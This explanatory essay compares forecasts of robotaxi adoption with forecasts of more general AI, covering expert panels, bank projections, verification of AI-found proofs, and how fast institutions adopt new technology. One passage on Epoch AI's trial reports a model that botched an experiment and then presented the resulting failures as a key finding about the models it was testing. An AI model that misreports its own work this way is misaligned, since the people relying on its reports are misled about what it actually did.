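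Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the panel's report, explained a forecast in an interview with Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland first checked the definitions and the starting figure, then looked at how other technologies had spread, and settled on a doubling every year. Finally, Mayland imagined that the forecast had failed and asked why. Musk might have turned many existing Teslas into robotaxis, or an accident might have led regulators to halt growth for a year.

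Mayland's medians were 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030, almost exactly three and six doublings of 0.27 per cent. Such results can depend heavily on the starting figure. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late October 2024, or 0.16 per cent of the organisers' total, and six doublings of that give only 10 per cent.

The medians also don't show how unsure the panellists were. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that the share in 2030 would be 8 per cent or less, and a 25 per cent chance that it would exceed 35 per cent. A share of 8 per cent would therefore disappoint most experts but not greatly surprise them. Even so, their forecast looks much more realistic than Musk's prediction that summer that robotaxis would be available to half of Americans by the end of 2025.

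### Analysts' revisions

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has revised its projections several times. In about 2024 it cut the share of new cars worldwide that it expected to be Level 4 in 2030 from about 3.5 to 2.5 per cent. It still expected robotaxi fleets to total "a few million" vehicles by 2030.

In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, up from 1,500. They would earn $7 billion a year and have about 8 per cent of the ride-hailing market, the same share as the superforecasters' median. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of American revenue to $19 billion. At the earlier forecast's annual revenue of $200,000 per car, this would require about 95,000 cars, which could provide 17 per cent of the organisers' figure of 13.6 million daily rides. But the bank expected about 1 million robotaxis worldwide in 2030, fewer than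 the "few million" it had forecast two years earlier.

The bank's figures for trucks became more pessimistic. In 2025 it put the cost of a driverless truck at $6.15 a mile, falling to $1.89 by 2030. A year later it estimated the 2025 cost at $8.56 and expected a cost of $2.03 in 2035. The two estimates may not include exactly the same expenses, but the bank clearly expected the savings to come later than it had before.

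Goldman raised its American robotaxi forecast after Waymo's ridership grew, and the earlier cuts followed several years of disappointment. Such projections partly reflect recent news, so a reader who has already taken that news into account risks counting it twice.

Other firms have scaled back their forecasts further. Accenture once projected as many as 23 million autonomous vehicles on American roads by 2035, according to Future Agenda, while Goldman now expects about 3 million. In 2017 BCG forecast that autonomous vehicles would cover about a quarter of the miles driven in America by 2030. Its *Autonomous Vehicles* now says only that robotaxis are likely to be present "in large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the same forecast and predicts that Europe will stay cautious until at least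 2030. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility ruled out widespread use for a decade, and that forecast is still plausible.

### Litman's comparison with older car technologies

Todd Litman, who founded the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, bases his forecasts on how long earlier car technologies took to spread after they first went on sale. Automatic gearboxes took about 50 years, and navigation systems more than 30. Air bags took 25, and reached every new American car only because the government required them. Litman then chooses a launch date for cars that can drive themselves anywhere, assumes they will be expensive at first, and allows for the decades it takes to replace the cars already on the road.

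In April 2026 this method gave 2045 as the year when half of new vehicles would be autonomous, and 2060 for half of all vehicles in use. The first date is optimistic even by Litman's own figures, because a table in the same Victoria Transport Policy Institute report shows autonomous vehicles making up 20 to 40 per cent of new sales in the 2040s and not reaching half until the 2050s.

Litman's dates have slipped too. In *Ready or waiting?* (2014), Litman assumed "for argument's sake" that fully autonomous cars would be on sale in about 2020, and the 2026 report puts that in the late 2020s. According to *Automated Taxi Booking Operations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Litman expected in the early 2019 edition that half of new vehicles would be autonomous around 2040 and half of all vehicles around 2050. By the 2026 report, those dates were five and ten years later, respectively.

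The slip in the launch date shows a limit of the method. Past adoption of gearboxes and air bags can suggest how long a product takes to spread once people can buy it, but not when engineers will finish a product that doesn't exist yet. Litman had to get the launch date from somewhere else, and like almost everyone's, his date was too early.

The comparison also suits private cars better than taxis, because a driver had to pay extra for an automatic gearbox and then keep the car for years, whereas a robotaxi passenger only has to choose a ride. In 2014 Litman expected autonomous cars to be costly novelties through the 2020s, with a licensed driver ready at the wheel. By 2020 Waymo was carrying passengers with no driver in the car. Jack Opiola, a transport consultant whose view appeared beside Litman's article, was even further off, saying that a car driving itself through a city while its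 driver read a newspaper wouldn't happen "in our lifetimes".

### Why the forecasts seem to disagree

The panel's forecast of 20 per cent by 2030 is for taxi rides, while Litman's forecast of half by 2060 is for all vehicles on the road. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that one forecaster is far more optimistic than the other.

| Source | Forecast | What it counts | Level so far |
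|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues (experts) | 20% in 2030 | US ride-hailing trips | 0.5 to 1% |
| Goldman Sachs (2025) | 8% in 2030 | US ride-hailing market | 0.5 to 1% of trips |
| Goldman Sachs (2026) | About 1 million in 2030 | Robotaxis worldwide | About 7,000 in 2025 |
| BCG (2017) | 23–26% in 2030 | US miles in shared driverless electric cars | About 0.008% |
| World Economic Forum | 40 to 80 by 2035 | Cities with "large numbers" of robotaxis | Depends on what counts as large |
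| Victoria Transport Policy Institute | Half by 2045 | New vehicles that need no driver anywhere | None |
| Victoria Transport Policy Institute | Half by 2060 | All vehicles in use | None |

If the experts are right about 2030, robotaxis would give about a billion rides a year. At ten miles each, those rides would make up about 0.3 per cent of the distance Americans drive, or 10 billion miles. The 113,000 cars needed would be about 0.04 per cent of the country's vehicles. Robotaxis would then have a fifth of ride-hailing, twice the one-tenth threshold for wide use, but almost nothing would have changed for people who drive their own cars, so Litman's dates could still be right, or even too early.

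Progress looks even faster when measured by the number of cities. Waymo's 15 urban areas and Baidu's 30 cities, which include test sites, already total more than 40, nine years before the World Economic Forum's date. Whether the forecast has nearly come true depends on how many cars count as a "large number", and Tesla's 34 cars in Houston are probably too few.

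## What these errors imply for forecasts of more general AI

People often cite driverless cars as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, is further off than its developers expect. They argue that the dates experts gave for driverless cars were too early, and that the causes of that error also apply to general AI, above all the large gap between a good demonstration and a reliable product. They conclude that the current dates for general AI should be pushed back too.

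Forecasts of when more general AI will arrive vary widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The expert panel that forecast robotaxi use is much more cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

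The argument doesn't establish how much later a forecast date should be. Driverless cars typically took about twice as long as companies had forecast. Doubling the wait in Amodei's forecast would move its date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, and doubling the wait in the panel's forecast would move its date from 2050 to about 2074. But the factor of two comes mostly from companies forecasting their own launches less than five years ahead, so it applies better to Amodei's forecast than to the panel's.

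### Who was too early about cars

Many people who knew the field never believed the early dates. In early 2016, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets because the people he talked to disagreed with him. Most of those in technology and academia thought 50 per cent was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. Christiano (2023) admitted in *Self driving car bets* that he had lost.

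Christiano's acquaintances weren't a random sample of experts, but most car executives had similar doubts in 2015. So the public dates were too early partly because the public heard from the optimists.

In April 2016, Christiano gave self-driving services a 60 per cent chance of reaching ten cities before the bet's deadline. In hindsight he would have said 30 to 40 per cent, and he thought 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. Waymo reached ten urban areas by March 2026, which took about 1.4 times as long as the bet allowed. In 2023 a reader asked for a new forecast, and Christiano's median for ten of the 50 biggest cities was early 2026, two and a half years away. That forecast was close, and he made it with a working service in Phoenix to judge from.

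In the same essay, Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI as useful to the economy as cheap simulations of any human expert, would arrive by July 2033. He pointed out that the people building driverless cars had thought 30 per cent was too high for his bet, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for transformative AI. The two cases do differ in this way, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and Christiano chose whose opinions to count.

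### When a machine can try again

A car has one attempt at each situation, and a failure can kill someone, so a car that got through only one junction in 1,000 would be useless. Much digital work allows many attempts, and a low success rate can be enough if somebody can recognise a success. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that succeeds once in 1,000 tries therefore has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000.

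OpenAI took advantage of this in September 2026, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of AI agents (programs that work through a task by themselves) to try different approaches. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and checking it took another 17 hours. The failed attempts harmed nobody, though the computing probably cost millions of dollars, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

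Mathematicians can also check such a proof quickly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. By contrast, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

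Self-driving cars are also limited to the computer on board. One reader of Christiano's essay estimated that ten times as much computing would cut a Tesla's range by about 6 per cent, and that a hundred times as much would cut it severely. A model in a data centre can use far more power and run for days on a hard question.

Christiano argues that driving is unusual, for people as well as AI, in depending so much on constant vigilance. Software engineers can test their code and think before they release it, so he sees little reason to expect reliability to hold back software as much as it held back cars. But in his interview with Patel, Karpathy compared driving with software agents and said that serious software has the same problem, because one mistake could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He expected agents that could work like employees to take about a decade.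 Christiano's argument holds for software such as prototypes, which can crash without harming anyone, and Karpathy's for programs that must make very few errors, such as those that move a bank's customers' money.

Even an unreliable program can save labour if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes to do and *c* minutes to check, and the person redoes it whenever the program gets it wrong. If the program is right with probability *p*, the person spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* minutes on the task, which is less than *h* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. For a task that takes an hour to do and 20 minutes to check, a program that is right half the time saves ten minutes on average. A safety driver has to watch the whole trip, so *c* equals *h* and a supervised robotaxi saves no labour.

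### High scores and unfinished work

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra also ranked first on Epoch's index of test results, with a record score in mathematics (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

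Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they roughly tied on the index. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That weakens the case for retries, because extra attempts help little if a model can't recognise the best one.

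Epoch's trial supports the comparison with cars in one respect, which is that a model can score well and still need somebody to check everything. If a report has to meet 20 criteria and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2 per cent of the time. For nine reports in ten to meet all 20, the chance for each criterion would have to be 99.5 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real failures tend to cluster on the harder criteria.

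AI already does some of this work, however. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. They could do so without buying a vehicle or applying for a permit, which deploying self-driving cars can require.

### The speed of institutions

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the changes people and organisations make to use the products. These changes, they argue, happen only as fast as institutions can adapt, however fast the methods improve. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their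 buildings and production lines around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

Radiology fits their account well, since hospitals employ more radiologists than they did before the software arrived. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster Reynolds interviewed, sees robotaxis similarly. He compares AI to a battery that charges as the technology becomes more capable and discharges, more slowly, as people put it to use.

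The main objection is that digital products can reach users almost at once. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users. Waymo took more than five years from its first public driverless service to reach half a million rides a week. Anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, and OpenAI can give the same people each improved version without building local depots like those a robotaxi service needs.

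Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use a product, since somebody who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a user. Generative AI assisted with about 4 per cent of American working hours in late 2024, according to the expert panel's starting figure, and the panel's median forecast for 2030 was 18 per cent. If the panel is right, AI will pass the one-tenth threshold for wide use at work within about eight years of ChatGPT's release. That would be much faster than the spread of robotaxis, but much slower than the growth in users.

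AI that assists people also spreads more easily than AI that replaces them. Another reader of Christiano's essay expected AI to be an increasingly capable assistant long before it could take over whole jobs. Cars have followed that order, since Level 2 driver-assistance features were in wide use years ago and robotaxis still are not.

### The same panel's forecast about mathematics

The panel also made a forecast about AI in mathematics that can be compared with its robotaxi forecast. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

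| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' figures come from LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025), and Mayland's come from the interview with Reynolds. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5 per cent, almost the same as the experts'.

AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey: Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the Riemann proof as correct the day after Alpöge released it. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

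Under the panel's rules, though, neither problem counts as solved yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution, and five specialists would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it will consider a solution only after the solution has been published in an approved outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. These requirements rule out 2027 but leave 2030 possible, although the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

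The official answer could reverse the ranking of the two forecasts. If the institute recognises either solution by the end of 2030, the median expert's Brier score for that date will be about 0.64 and Mayland's 0.36 (lower is better). If recognition takes longer, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16, and the median expert will rank higher even though AI proved the results four years before the deadline.

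High and low forecasters differed partly over whether to believe a company's prediction. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. According to LEAP, high forecasters often cited this as strong evidence, while low forecasters mostly ignored it or dismissed companies' claims. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved Navier–Stokes about two months after Hassabis's date. A forecaster who doubled every company's timeline because of the record of driverless cars would have expected a solution in 2028.

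Other low forecasters argued that current kinds of AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such problems. The two proofs are strong evidence against that view. They are much weaker evidence that the panel's 20 per cent was a mistake, because an event with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Suppose an observer thinks that events the panel calls 20 per cent likely are equally likely to have a true rate of 20 per cent or 50 per cent. Seeing one such event happen should raise the observer's confidence in the higher rate from 50 to 71 per cent. The second proof adds little, because both depended on the same recent progress in AI.

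Still, it is hard to apply one correction to all the panel's forecasts. Its robotaxi forecasts now look too high, especially the 7 per cent for 2027, while its odds on mathematics look, if anything, too low. Adding years to both would improve the robotaxi forecasts but make the mathematics ones worse.

### Capability dates

The history of driverless cars is a better reason to widen the range of dates in forecasts of AI capability than to make the dates later. Companies took longer than they expected to build a car that needed no driver, but progress in mathematics came sooner than mathematicians expected. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot reported that the mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" to a proof from the approaches Claude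 was then using. The proof came three months later, though Maynard may have been right about those approaches.

The panel has also slightly underestimated the pace of progress in software. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, judged by how long they take a human expert. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

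The long tail matters more for AGI because the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, a system on sale must outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is closer to Level 5 driving automation than to Level 4, since falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the date. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a looser definition, an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick and the median expert may therefore disagree much less about the technology than the gap between their dates, 2026 and 2050, suggests.

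People can also mistake one kind of forecast for another. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say AI progress by 2030 had been "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Deployment dates

Amodei's date and the panel's are both mainly about capability, so the slow spread of robotaxis is a poor reason to push them back. It is a better reason to doubt early dates for later effects, such as AI replacing most of a profession. There is more reason for doubt when a use resembles driving than when it resembles photo search, which spread quickly because mistakes were harmless and people already had the machines to use it.

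| Use of AI | If it makes a mistake | What it needs in order to spread | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a proof | A computer rejects the proof | Computing power | Photo search |
| Drafting text or charts | A person corrects them | A person to check | Photo search |
| Writing a software prototype | The programmer tries again | A way to test it | Photo search |
| Changing a bank's payment software | Customers may lose money | Thorough tests and approval | Driving |
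| Reading scans without a doctor | A patient may go untreated | A licence and new payment rules | Driving |
| Household robots | Someone may get hurt | Machines, repairs and safety tests | Driving |

For uses that resemble driving, doubling a company's stated wait is a reasonable starting point until the company has a working service. After that, the service's growth is a better guide. For uses that resemble photo search, most of the wait is for the capability itself, so a forecaster who adds a decade for adoption may predict a date that is far too late.

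The same product can move from one group to the other. A program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check is like photo search. If the law firm stops checking, an error may seriously harm a client before anybody notices it, so the program then needs the kind of reliability that took Waymo years to achieve.
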